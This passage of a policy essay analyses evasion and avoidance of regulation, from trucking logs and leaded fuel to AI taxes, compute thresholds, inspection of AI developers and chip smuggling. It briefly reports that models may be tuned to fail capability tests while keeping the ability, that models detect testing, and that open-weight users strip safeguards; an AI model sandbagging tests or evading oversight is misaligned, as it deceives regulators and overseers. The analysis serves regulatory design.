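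Roads did not become safer, however. Single-truck owners averaged 11.6% more crashes per week in 2018 than in the same part of 2017, while the large companies averaged slightly fewer. Citations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely, also rose.

| Size of company | Unsafe-driving citations, change from 2017 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| One truck | +43.4% |
| Two to six trucks | +18.6% |
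| Large companies that already had electronic logs | +6.5% |

A summary by the University of Arkansas gives the increase for single-truck owners as 26%, apparently after adjusting for other influences.

Most of these drivers are paid by how much they deliver, so those who had been working extra hours lost income when the log prevented it. Suppose a driver used to cover 600 miles in 12 hours, averaging 50 miles an hour, but recorded only 11 hours. Covering that distance in 11 actual hours requires an average of about 55 miles an hour, which means driving faster on the open road to make up for traffic jams. Small companies also have less flexibility. A large company can leave spare trailers at a customer's warehouse for its drivers to swap, while a small company's driver has to spend part of the limited workday waiting for loading.

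Criminologists call this offence displacement. The electronic log made one kind of breach easier to detect but did not change drivers' reasons for breaking rules, so some switched to a breach the device does not record. Research has linked fatal truck crashes more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue, so the switch may have cancelled out the log's benefit. The US Department of Transportation had predicted that the logs would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

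The evidence that safety did not improve is stronger than the evidence that it got worse. Scott and colleagues accounted for the growth of freight traffic and the number of inspections, and still found no improvement among small companies relative to large ones. They say only that crashes may have increased, and their data cover only five months of strict enforcement. Critics quoted in *ELD Mandate* (Lockridge, 2022) argued that the researchers should have looked at crashes caused by fatigue. Balthrop replied that those are hard to identify, and that citations show more clearly how people drive. Fatigue crashes may well have fallen while crashes from rushing rose, but even then the logs would not have reduced the total number of crashes.

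Rules on AI could shift risk in the same way. If inspectors measure the computing power a developer uses in training, but nobody checks how thoroughly it tests the finished model, a developer that has fallen behind may catch up by testing less. A regulator can monitor the unchecked activity too, or reduce the pressure to catch up. Scott and colleagues favour reducing the pressure in trucking, and suggest more flexible hours for drivers who get stuck at warehouses.

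### What separates high from low evasion

The cost of complying explains surprisingly little about how often people evaded the rules in these cases. The owners of about one car in seven evaded a rule to save 6% on fuel, while airlines pay for a second pilot even though the cost may rival their profits. Differences within each case are more informative, because the rule and its cost stay roughly the same while something else changes.

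One such difference was the chance of being noticed. In California, misfuelling was more than twice as common at self-service pumps as at pumps run by attendants. Schwartz and colleagues report that in the EPA's 1982 survey, 6.2% of vehicles were misfuelled in areas with regular emissions inspections, against 15.1% elsewhere. Drivers presumably saved a similar amount per gallon in both. But the inspected areas may have differed in other ways, and the gap narrowed the next year as misfuelling increased in the inspected areas. Inspections that do not look specifically for a breach may lose their effect once people learn what goes undetected.

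The more possible evaders there are, the more thinly a regulator has to spread its inspectors. Even before 2017, large haulage companies had very few violations of the hours rules and had already chosen to install electronic logs. A company with thousands of drivers has a safety rating to protect and would need many people to keep quiet about false records, while someone with a single truck has no colleagues who might report them. The EPA had fewer targets in the diesel case because it pursued sellers. It knew of only 32 manufacturers of the software, compared with more than half a million modified trucks.

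Those manufacturers also made evasion easier. Few truck owners could have disabled the controls by themselves, but they could buy a finished product, which reduced e to the product's price plus the risk to the warranty and resale value. Buyers came from all 50 states and about 83% of counties. Leaded fuel was even easier to get, because it made up 45% of all fuel sales and was sold at the next pump. A regulator can't ban the sale of a means of evasion that also has a legal use, as leaded fuel did for older cars, without hurting people who are obeying the law.

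Whether people break a rule also depends on who is harmed. A driver who used leaded fuel saved seven cents a gallon, while the lead ended up in the blood of other people's children. Pickup owners breathe very little of their own trucks' exhaust. By contrast, flying an airliner without its second pilot would endanger the remaining pilot. Truck drivers fall in between. Driving tired endangers them as well as others, but the risk on any one night is small and they are certain to be paid.

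These differences tend to occur together, so a few cases can't show which matters most. Pickup owners were numerous, hard to observe, well supplied with tools and mostly unharmed by the pollution, and any one of these might explain much of the tampering. People who use AI models are more like pickup owners than airlines. There are more than a billion of them, most work unobserved, and a safeguard against helping someone build a weapon protects strangers. The companies that train the most capable models, like Volkswagen and its competitors, are few enough that a regulator could examine each one closely.

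## Taxes on AI and the hiding, moving or splitting of what is taxed

A tax sets a firm's compliance cost directly, whereas the government doesn't know in advance what a human review requirement will cost each firm. If an AI company owes 3% of its revenue in tax, its compliance penalty, c, is that 3% plus the cost of bookkeeping, minus whatever it recovers by raising prices. The tax also raises money that the government can spend on inspectors or on people who lose their jobs.

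Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, expect firms to respond to a tax by using less of what is taxed, switching to something untaxed, or passing the cost on to customers. They warn that some may treat the tax as a fee and change nothing. That may be tolerable when data centres raise a town's electricity bills, because the revenue can pay for relief. It is much worse if a developer pays the fee and then publishes the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall them.

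A tax on computing would also fall on safety work. OpenAI's system for monitoring its own research uses about a fifth as much computing as the activity it watches. A 10% tax on computing would make that monitoring 10% more expensive, so a developer trying to save money might monitor less.

A tax must be based on a measurable quantity, such as dollars, kilowatt-hours or tokens. Firms can reduce what they owe by hiding that quantity, moving it to another country, or splitting it so that each part stays below a threshold. Hiding it is evasion, but moving or splitting it is usually lawful avoidance, which sanctions don't deter.

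### What a government could measure

The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| What the government taxes | Hiding it | Moving it | Splitting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hard at first sale, because few companies make the best ones; easier after resale | Easy before installation, expensive afterwards | Easy, by spreading them among subsidiaries |
| Computation | Easy on a firm's own machines, harder on rented ones | Easy, by running the work in a data centre abroad | Easy, by dividing a job among several companies |
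| Tokens sold | Fairly easy, because the provider does the counting | Hard if the tax depends on where the customer is | Possible, by selling through several small firms |
| Profits | Fairly hard in a company with audited accounts | Easy, by paying licence fees to a foreign subsidiary | Possible, by dividing them among subsidiaries |
| Replaced labour | Very easy, because nobody records a job that a firm never created | Easy, by moving the work | Easy, by leaving posts unfilled a few at a time |

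Replaced labour is the hardest to measure, although many supporters of these taxes care about it most. Employers pay payroll tax on people but not on software, so replacing an employee with AI cuts a firm's tax bill. Faivre and Cen see a payroll tax on AI as the natural remedy, but find it hard to say what an AI "worker" earns. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin raised the same difficulty with physical machines when he asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

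Electricity is much easier to measure because utilities already meter it. Since 1 July 2026, Virginia has charged data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers* explains that the utility adds the tax to its monthly invoice. A data centre that generates its own power has to report and pay the tax itself, which makes cheating easier.

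Virginia's electricity tax on data centers will probably change little about how companies use AI. If renting an AI chip costs $2 an hour, and the chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the tax adds 1.5 cents an hour, or less than 1%. Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, reports that the state will keep at most $600 million a year, which it would collect on about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. The state refunds anything above that, so once operators as a group reach the limit, they pay no more tax in total for using more power. The state also kept its sales tax exemption for their equipment.

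### Proposals to tax tokens, revenue and data centres

In August 2026 three Democrats in the US House introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), large AI companies would owe the greater of 2% of the value of their tokens and 3% of their revenue from AI services. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models.

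Companies can also run open-weight models themselves, without buying tokens. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), a company doing this would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. The company could avoid the tax by arguing that it used the model to serve more customers with the same staff, which an auditor would find hard to disprove.

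The investor Mark Cuban would instead charge a fixed sum of less than 50 cents per million tokens, Digital Today reports. A fixed sum is risky when prices change quickly. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites an estimate that prices per token have fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year. If a million tokens cost $10, a 50-cent tax is 5% of the price. After a two-hundredfold fall, they would cost 5 cents, and the tax would be ten times the price. Prices for the newest models have fallen much less, so the same tax would add proportionally most to the price of the cheapest AI. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids this problem.

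A tax on computing operations would shrink as software became more efficient. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, describe a model that writes a website's code in 1,000 tokens. If engineers halve the computation it needs, the tax also halves, although the model still replaces the same amount of human work. They therefore prefer a token tax, but concede that computation may be easier to audit.

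*Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by Senator Ron Wyden's Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee, suggests taxing data centres' gross receipts at a low single-digit percentage. Receipts are harder to disguise than profits, but a tax on them is owed even if the operator makes no profit. Under a 3% tax, an operator whose profit is 2% of its receipts would owe 150% of that profit. In *Senator Wyden's AI Tax*, an article for the free-market Cato Institute, Michel (2026) warns that tax rates on data centres could exceed 100%.

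Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax equal to half of an AI company's equity, payable in shares (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). The shares would go into a public fund that pays Americans an annual dividend. The government would share in future profits and would not need to count tokens or computation. But a one-off tax gives a developer no reason to change how it builds or uses AI afterwards.

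### Why economists recommend low taxes on robots

Rates of 2% or 3% are close to the rates economists have calculated for industrial robots. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models an economy in which robots replace workers in routine jobs and make other workers more productive. The government wants to help the routine workers, but it can observe only people's incomes, not their jobs. If it gives generous support to everyone on a low income, a highly paid engineer can work a few hours a week and collect the same support. A tax on robots narrows the wage gap between routine workers and others, so the engineer has less to gain from cutting their hours, and the government can offer more generous support.

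Taxing robots lowers output because firms use fewer of them. In the 2020 revision of the paper, the best tax rate is 5.1% in the decade starting in 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the third and zero after that. The tax helps older workers who chose their occupation before robots became cheap and can't retrain. Young people can still choose an occupation, and generous support for routine workers would encourage them to train for jobs that are disappearing.

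Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, relied less on assumptions about how factories work. They used measurements of how industrial robots affected high and low wages in the United States between 1990 and 2007 to calculate the robot tax that best complements the income tax. Their main estimate was 4.28%, and other assumptions raised it to as much as 6.42%. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, MIT's account of the published study, gives a range of 1% to 3.7%. In both versions, the best tax is small because income taxes and benefits can already reduce inequality without discouraging firms from using better machines.

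In Costinot and Werning's formula, the tax rate is also lower when a country spends more on the technology, if the effect on wages is the same. Total US wages were $245 for every dollar spent on robots, but only $26 for every dollar spent on Chinese imports. A 1% increase in either had a similar effect on relative wages, and the best tax on imports was only 0.07%. Firms spend far more on AI than they did on industrial robots, so the formula would give a lower rate for AI if its effect on wages were similar. The rate could be much higher if AI affected wages far more strongly.

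Robots mostly replaced routine work, whereas AI can also do the work of lawyers and programmers. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in these cognitive jobs start considering switching to manual ones, and suggests that this could happen soon.

In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) favor taxing AI services that consumers buy, but not chips, computing or business use of AI. They compare a tax on computing to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would reconsider if AI systems ran companies by themselves and reinvested nearly everything they earned, since that would leave little consumption to tax. (Korinek has an unpaid role on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the article.)

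These calculations cover wages and government revenue but not the risk of a catastrophe. A tax meant to reduce that risk would have to reflect the expected damage, so it could be far higher. It would also raise less money than one would expect from its rate. The Tax Policy Center points out that a tax shrinks its own base if it sharply reduces the use of AI, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

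### Paying firms to be safe

Tax law can also treat safe and unsafe firms differently. The law professors Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel want to adapt the tax credits that many companies already receive for research. TaxProf Blog's summary, *Eyal & Arbel*, lists credits for research on AI safety and for customers who buy safe AI, along with escalating tax penalties for companies that don't comply. The penalties would pay for public research on safety.

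A credit lowers c, but it reduces the gain from cheating only if the government checks before it pays. Otherwise a firm that falsely claims to take a precaution collects the credit too, just as it could collect the higher price that customers pay for safety. If the precaution costs 5% of revenue and the credit is worth 3%, paying only after an inspection that a cheating firm would fail cuts the gain from cheating from 5% of revenue to 2%. Taking the credit back from firms caught cheating also helps, because it adds to the sanction, F.

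Companies can also relabel ordinary spending as safety research. China once cut taxes for firms whose research spending passed a certain share of sales. Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about a quarter of the research spending these firms reported was relabeled from other expenses. Safety research may be even easier to relabel, because the same work often improves a product. For example, OpenAI could have claimed a tax credit for safety research for training InstructGPT, although it had good commercial reasons to do that work anyway.

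The penalties are an unreliable way to pay for public research. If they succeed in making companies comply, the revenue disappears.

### Hiding: missing imports and Danish audits

Tax evasion is hard to measure because successful evaders leave no record. In 2004, the economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei estimated it by comparing Hong Kong's records of its exports to China with China's records of the same goods as imports. Exporters had little reason to lie to Hong Kong, but importers owed China customs duty and value-added tax. For each type of product, the difference between the two records indicated how much was missing from China's.

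The gap between the records was about 3% larger for each additional percentage point of tax. Some importers understated the value of their goods. The gap was also larger when similar products were taxed at a low rate, which suggests that other importers declared their goods as those products.

If reported imports fell by 3% for every percentage point of tax, whatever the rate, revenue would peak at a tax of about 33%. Above that, raising the rate would lose more revenue to evasion than it gained. A 3% tax would shrink the reported tax base by about 9%. These figures are based on Chinese customs data from the late 1990s and don't predict the effect of a tax on AI, but the tax on tokens would offer similar opportunities for evasion. A company could describe a taxed AI service as ordinary software, just as importers declared their goods under a lower-taxed category.

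Evasion also depends on whether anyone else reports the same income. In an experiment that Henrik Kleven and colleagues published in 2011, the Danish tax authority selected more than 40,000 taxpayers and thoroughly audited a random half of them. The audited taxpayers had hidden a substantial share of the income that only they reported, but almost none of the income that employers and banks had already reported to the authority. When the authority sent some taxpayers letters threatening an audit, they declared more self-reported income.

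Denmark's low overall evasion therefore seems to come more from third-party reports, which covered about 95% of income, than from unusual honesty. The US tax agency, the IRS, similarly estimated that from 2014 to 2016 Americans failed to report about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but 55% of income that nobody else reports.

Third-party reports deter evasion by raising the probability of detection, p. In the United States, someone who commits civil tax fraud must pay the missing tax plus a penalty of 75%. The total is 1.75 times what the evader saved, so the expected payment exceeds the saving only if p is above 57%. Audits alone almost never make detection that likely, but a computer can do so at very little cost by comparing the employer's figure with the employee's.

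### Who could report on AI companies

Chip makers and cloud providers could report on AI companies for tax purposes, as employers do on their workers. Chip makers know who bought each shipment, and cloud providers know how much computing their customers rent. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud provider to check an AI company's token count and report the tax due to the government. Their tax would be a percentage of the bill.

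A dishonest AI company could interfere with the token count in several ways. The same text can be divided into tokens in different ways, so the company could report the smallest number. Reasoning models also produce many tokens that customers never see. The company could also secretly run a cheaper model than it claims.

If the cloud provider can't verify the token count from outside, Irwin and colleagues would charge a standard amount based on typical use of that kind of model, an idea they take from Norway's "norm" prices for oil. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the system, which companies would resist because it exposes trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods don't yet work, so a token tax would currently require these inspections.

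A tax on the amount billed may need less of this machinery than a fixed charge per token. If a provider inflates its token count to overcharge customers and understates it to the government, the customers' invoices will not match its tax return. Business customers keep invoices because they deduct the expense from their own taxes. However, Irwin and colleagues would exempt business customers, as would Korinek and Lockwood, and private consumers rarely keep or report records of what they paid. The exemption has good economic reasons, but it excludes the customers whose records are most useful for checking a provider's tax return.

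The comparison with employers is also weaker when the company reporting and the company being reported on are the same. Google designs chips, runs data centres and sells AI models, so a report from its cloud business about its AI business is close to a self-report. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a combined company, but its reports still wouldn't be independent.

A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines produces no bill that an outsider can see. Cuban would exempt open-source and local use. If the tax were 10% and running a model in-house cost only 5% more than buying tokens before tax, firms could lawfully save money by switching. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find firms that run models in-house. The register would show where the hardware was, but not what it was used for.

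### Moving: ships and servers

Shipowners can escape their own country's costs by registering ships in Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands, without moving the business or changing the route. The US Maritime Administration estimated in 2011 that an American-registered ship in foreign trade cost about $20,000 a day to operate, compared with $7,500 for a foreign one, mainly because of higher crew costs. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade agency, ships registered outside their owner's country rose from about two-fifths of world tonnage in the late 1980s to more than 70% by the 2010s.

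Only a small American fleet remains in foreign trade, and it relies on subsidies and on government cargo reserved for American ships. But the law allows only American-registered ships to carry trade between American ports, so an owner who registers abroad loses that business. Owners accept the high costs of a rule if it applies to every ship serving their market, but register elsewhere if it applies only to ships on a particular register.

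AI companies can also move some of what is taxed. A finished data centre can't move, but its owner can build the next one in another country, and customers barely notice whether their answers come from Virginia or Ireland. Profits are even easier to move, because a company can assign the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a tax haven and pay that subsidiary licence fees. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinational companies shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015.

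A tax based on the customer's location is much harder to escape. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* points out that Britain would collect the same amount from such a tax whether the servers were in London or Oregon. Wyden's staff apply the idea even to data centres in space, by taxing American customers' payments to any that claim to be foreign. They have not yet decided how to treat ordinary foreign data centres that serve Americans.

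Other governments may object to such a tax. Irwin and colleagues recall that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, most of which American companies provide. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Countries acting together would be harder to pressure.

A company can also stay where it is and withhold its product. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its new image-handling models in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Apple held back its AI features there, citing competition law, and launched most of them in April 2025. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, about two months after its wider launch, following questions from the Irish privacy regulator.

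These cases concern privacy and competition rules, not taxes, and two of the three were delays. They suggest that large companies rarely abandon a rich market for long. A company gains from leaving only if compliance costs more than it earns there, and a tax of 2% or 3% would seldom raise costs that far. But even when a tax is far too low to justify leaving, a company can gain from threatening to leave, because the threat is easy to make and may persuade the legislature to back down.

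### Splitting: the fiftieth employee

Many French labour laws, such as those requiring firms to set up a works council and share profits with staff, apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that French manufacturers clustered just below this threshold, with more than twice as many at 49 employees as at 50. They estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. For a firm with 50 employees, that is a little more than one person's pay, so hiring the fiftieth employee costs about as much as hiring two.

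When small firms stopped growing, workers stayed in less productive firms, and some lost their jobs because wages did not fall to absorb the cost. Garicano and colleagues put the total loss at 3.4% of French national income, or 0.9% if wages had been fully flexible. Some of what looked like lawful avoidance may have been evasion, with firms under-reporting their size. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier found much less clustering in payroll records, which list each worker, than in the firms' own tax returns.

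AI laws use similar cut-offs for computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it imposes additional duties on the provider. California and New York set their cut-off at 10²⁶. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original's training computation, so a company that uses 30% avoids a provider's duties.

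There is no good evidence that developers stop short of these limits to avoid the law. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, so the European limit did not keep leading developers below it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a third of that amount, but a shortage of advanced chips explains this better than European law does. Clustering just below the limits would also be hard to detect, because most leading developers keep their training computation secret, whereas French firms report how many people they employ.

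Leading developers also have less reason to stay below the threshold than a French manufacturer does, because the duties are mostly tests and documents, and ten times as much computation can produce a far better model. Avoidance is more likely among smaller developers that would only just exceed the threshold. They could shift some computation from training to answering, or train a small model on a larger one's answers.

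Chip makers have designed products to fit under a limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed cut from 600 to 400. Exporting the A800 to China was legal until the government rewrote the rule a year later. The extra sales to China were worth far more than the cost of the redesign.

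Tax proposals contain thresholds too. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI companies with revenue below a set amount. A proposal by Senator Mark Warner would remove a tax break for data centres used at least 20% for AI, according to the Tax Foundation, so an operator could spread AI work across several sites and keep each at 19%. Wyden's staff try to prevent such manoeuvres by the largest companies. For an operator with more than $25 billion of data centre assets, the government would estimate each site's minimum receipts from its costs plus a normal profit. The operator would owe tax on at least that amount, even if it sold computing cheaply to its own subsidiary.

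A legislature can also remove the sudden jump in tax at the threshold by taxing only the revenue above it. Suppose companies with revenue above $500 million owe 3%. If the tax applies to all of their revenue, growing from $499 million to $501 million costs a company about $15 million, and it would do better to turn the extra customers away or send them to a separate firm. If the tax applies only to revenue above $500 million, the same growth costs $30,000.

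## How AI evasion is detected and what it costs the evader

The 20% chance of punishment and the 1% cost of concealment in the worked example were placeholders, and no single pair of numbers could fit everyone who might break an AI rule. A developer with thousands of employees has far more to hide than someone running a downloaded model at home. As in taxation, p usually depends on whether an outsider has a record of what the evader did.

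### A frontier developer

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, points out that the data centres that train the largest models need so much electricity and land that satellite images and monitoring of the power grid reveal them. But these methods show only how big a site is. They can't detect whether a developer skips a required safety test or leaves an incident out of its report, because it would use the same buildings either way.

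Somebody has to look inside the developer to find such breaches. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking whether anyone is doing forbidden AI research. Scher wrote about an international ban, but the 12 mechanisms that apply to openly declared organisations would also suit a national regulator. Inspectors could work full-time at the developer, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read all of the developer's code and report only what looks forbidden, which would protect trade secrets. Five or more employees from different divisions could sign a statement that no such research was going on. Scher expects automated checks to work best, because a skilled cheat could easily produce false signatures. The AI system might still be fooled, and inspectors would have to check that it saw all the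 code.

A regulator could also test finished models for abilities that the developer's declared work doesn't explain. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a legal critique of proposals to register and license AI, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) warn that a developer could adjust a model to fail a test while keeping the ability. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so Scher would treat a test result only as a reason to investigate further.

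Finding a breach achieves little if nobody acts on it. Guha and colleagues give the example of American clinical trials, whose sponsors must record their results in a federal database. Almost 55% of the trials in one sample broke the reporting rules. Penalties could reach thousands of dollars a day, but officials avoided imposing them. The chance of a penalty, p, was therefore close to zero, even though anyone could see that results were missing. Rules on reporting AI incidents could also go unenforced.

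Small experiments are much harder to detect than large training runs. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the new methods behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them, which gives inspectors another chance to detect the work.

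Employees are often the best source of information about a breach. Suppose each employee who knows about one has a 3% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 9% if three people know, 26% if ten know, and 95% if a hundred know. This assumes that they decide independently, and colleagues who all believe in the project are less likely to talk. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. On the $200 million sanction in the worked example, the reward would be $20–60 million, enough to make up for a lost career. On California's maximum fine of $1 million, it would be at most $300,000, which might be less than a year's pay for a senior AI researcher. When the reward is a share of the sanction, a larger sanction (F) also raises the probability of detection (p).

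The burden of evasion depends on which rule a developer breaks. Rahman estimates that in one scenario, training on dispersed hardware would cost about three times as much as training in one place, but doesn't regard this as a substantial barrier. Finding staff may be harder. Scher guesses that tens of thousands of people could help advance the most capable AI, and that a criminal ban would cut total effort to 1–10% of its former level because most researchers and investors would stay away. That figure is speculative, as Scher says. A secret project also couldn't use cloud providers that check their customers, or sell to businesses that ask how the model was built.

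Skipping a safety test involves none of these difficulties. The developer needs to file a false report and keep the few people who would have run the test quiet, so e may be well under 1% of revenue.

### A business that skips required review

Even fewer outsiders can see what Firm B does. Its AI provider can count the requests but can't tell whether anybody reads the answers. A supplier notices when Firm B gets a payment wrong but can't see how the payment was approved. Journalists, not inspectors, made public the allegations that Cigna's reviews were cursory.

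An auditor can compare the approval log with records the firm keeps for other reasons. Suppose the log shows 300,000 payments in a month, each reviewed for two minutes. Those reviews would take 10,000 hours, or about 60 full-time jobs. If the payroll lists five reviewers, the log is false. Firm B could hire another 55 people to make the payroll match the log, but then it would save nothing on wages. It could instead record ten seconds per payment, and the auditor would have to decide whether anyone can check an invoice that quickly.

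The larger problem is the number of firms. Guha and colleagues worry that regulators would receive more registrations than they could handle, since Hugging Face alone already hosted more than 120,000 models when they wrote. The businesses that use such models are even harder to track. If 100,000 of them must have human review, the regulator can audit 5,000 a year, and an audit exposes half of the false logs, then the chance of detection, p, is 2.5% a year. Firm B gains a net $7 million a year from evasion, so the break-even sanction is $280 million, or almost three years' profit.

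Registration could help the regulator choose which firms to audit. Guha and colleagues explain that without a register, officials may not realise that several reports of harm concern the same system. They also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register.

Firm B's handicap of $3 million a year leaves out the mistakes that real reviewers would have caught. If the AI gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, it makes 3,600 mistakes a year. If each costs $500 and careful reviewers would have caught three-quarters of them, Firm B loses another $1.35 million a year, and the break-even sanction falls to $226 million. Evading human review costs less as AI becomes more reliable. If the AI made a tenth as many mistakes, the extra loss would shrink to $135,000 and the break-even sanction would rise back to about $275 million.

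A rare, enormous mistake could change this calculation. If Firm B's insurer learned that the firm had lied about its reviewers, it might refuse to cover the loss, and Firm B would have to pay all of it. An insurer also has a stronger reason than most parties to check the reviewers before it sells the policy.

### A user of openly released weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it on a private machine. The website that hosts the weights can see which accounts download them and which altered versions people upload. If the user rents chips, the cloud provider has a record of the rental, but nobody else can see what happens on the user's own computer. Anthropic can search stored requests to Fable 5 for signs of misuse, but a company that publishes its weights has none to search. The authorities usually learn of the misuse only when the user acts on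 the answers, for example by attacking a company's network.

Removing a safeguard in this way is often lawful avoidance rather than evasion, because no law or licence forbids it and the limit is one that another developer places on its own customers. In those cases the user faces only the legal penalties for any fraud or hacking that follows, and a criminal who isn't deterred by those is unlikely to be deterred by a rule about AI.

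The main handicap is a weaker model. Scher suggests that open models may be several months behind the best closed ones. The user also has to pay for hardware and get the model running without the developer's help. But the lag matters for a given task only until an open model can do it. If closed models learn to do something dangerous in January and an open one follows in September, the handicap for that task largely disappears then, and it doesn't return because nobody can recall the copies of the open model.

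Regulators therefore have a better chance of influencing the companies that publish the weights. Few companies can train a powerful model, and anyone can see when one is published, so the probability of detection, p, is close to 1. The penalty, F, is harder to impose. Guha and colleagues expect unlicensed development abroad to be especially hard to prevent, and many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that earn little in the countries that might want to punish them.

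The other possibility is to watch for the harm itself. Guha and colleagues argue that controlling the materials for a biological weapon may achieve more than controlling AI models, partly because Wikipedia gave much the same pointers as a chatbot did in a well-known student exercise. That comparison is out of date, because it used models from 2023, and by 2026 Anthropic considered its own model capable enough to justify blocking its use for nearly all of biology. Their advice about materials holds up better, because a supplier sees a suspicious order whichever model the customer consulted.

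### A buyer of export-controlled chips

Of the four cases, only chip smuggling has a market price that shows how much evasion is worth to evaders. The United States bans exports to China of Nvidia's most powerful chips, such as the B200 and the newer B300. Smugglers buy servers lawfully in another country and take them into China. Smuggling breaks American law, but selling the chips inside China is legal. Chinese buyers mainly fear American sanctions, and The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reports that many therefore keep the hardware off their own books.

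At first the restrictions barely affected prices. According to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, Chinese companies could at one time use banned chips in local data centres for less than Americans paid. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* reported that by July 2025 a server with eight B200 chips cost about 50% more in China than in the United States. Traders' later quotes for a server with eight B300s appear in The Standard, Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, the Chinese business magazine Caijing's *倒卖B300* (2026) and Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026).

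| Date and chip | Price in China | Price in the United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, B200 | $420,000–490,000 | About $300,000 | 1.5 |
| Late 2025, B300 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | About $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026, B300 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026, B300 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000–550,000 | 2–2.8 |
| October 2026, B300 | 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million) | $550,000 | 4.4 |
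| December 2026, B300 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $500,000–1.2 million | 2.5–6 |

The last ratio is so uncertain because the reports give different American prices. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* uses $500,000–600,000, while Freedom Bunker uses third-party listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million. The Chinese figures are uncertain too, because they are asking prices. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* warns that the online offers are unverified and that many sellers may be middlemen or scammers.

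Even on the most conservative figures, a buyer who pays $3 million for a $1.2 million server values escaping the restriction at $1.8 million at least. At American rates, $3 million would rent eight B300s for about six years, which is probably longer than the chips stay useful. But only the most eager buyers pay this much. Others use older chips or buy from Chinese makers such as Huawei, so the premium overstates what the restriction costs a typical firm.

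In late 2025, buyers paid a premium of only about 14% for smuggled servers, so smuggling was evidently easy. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and traders told Reuters that the crackdown was drying up supply. Evasion then became much more expensive for buyers, but smugglers who could still deliver earned far more per server.

Closing a lawful route had a similar effect. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent the chips in data centres in south-east Asia, which was a form of avoidance. A new American rule now requires those data centres to get approval before giving Chinese AI companies access to large groups of advanced chips, and some of those companies presumably turned to smugglers instead. According to Freedom Bunker, the rule also led data centres elsewhere to sell B300s they could no longer rent out, which may make servers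 cheaper for smugglers. Nvidia also told its partners to stop shipping servers to four countries in the region, so honest customers there lost supplies too.

The US government has reduced the gain from smuggling somewhat by permitting more sales to China. A January 2026 rule allows case-by-case exports of chips up to Nvidia's older H200, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that it could let through as many as a million chips. But as of April none had arrived, because the US and Chinese governments disagreed about the conditions.

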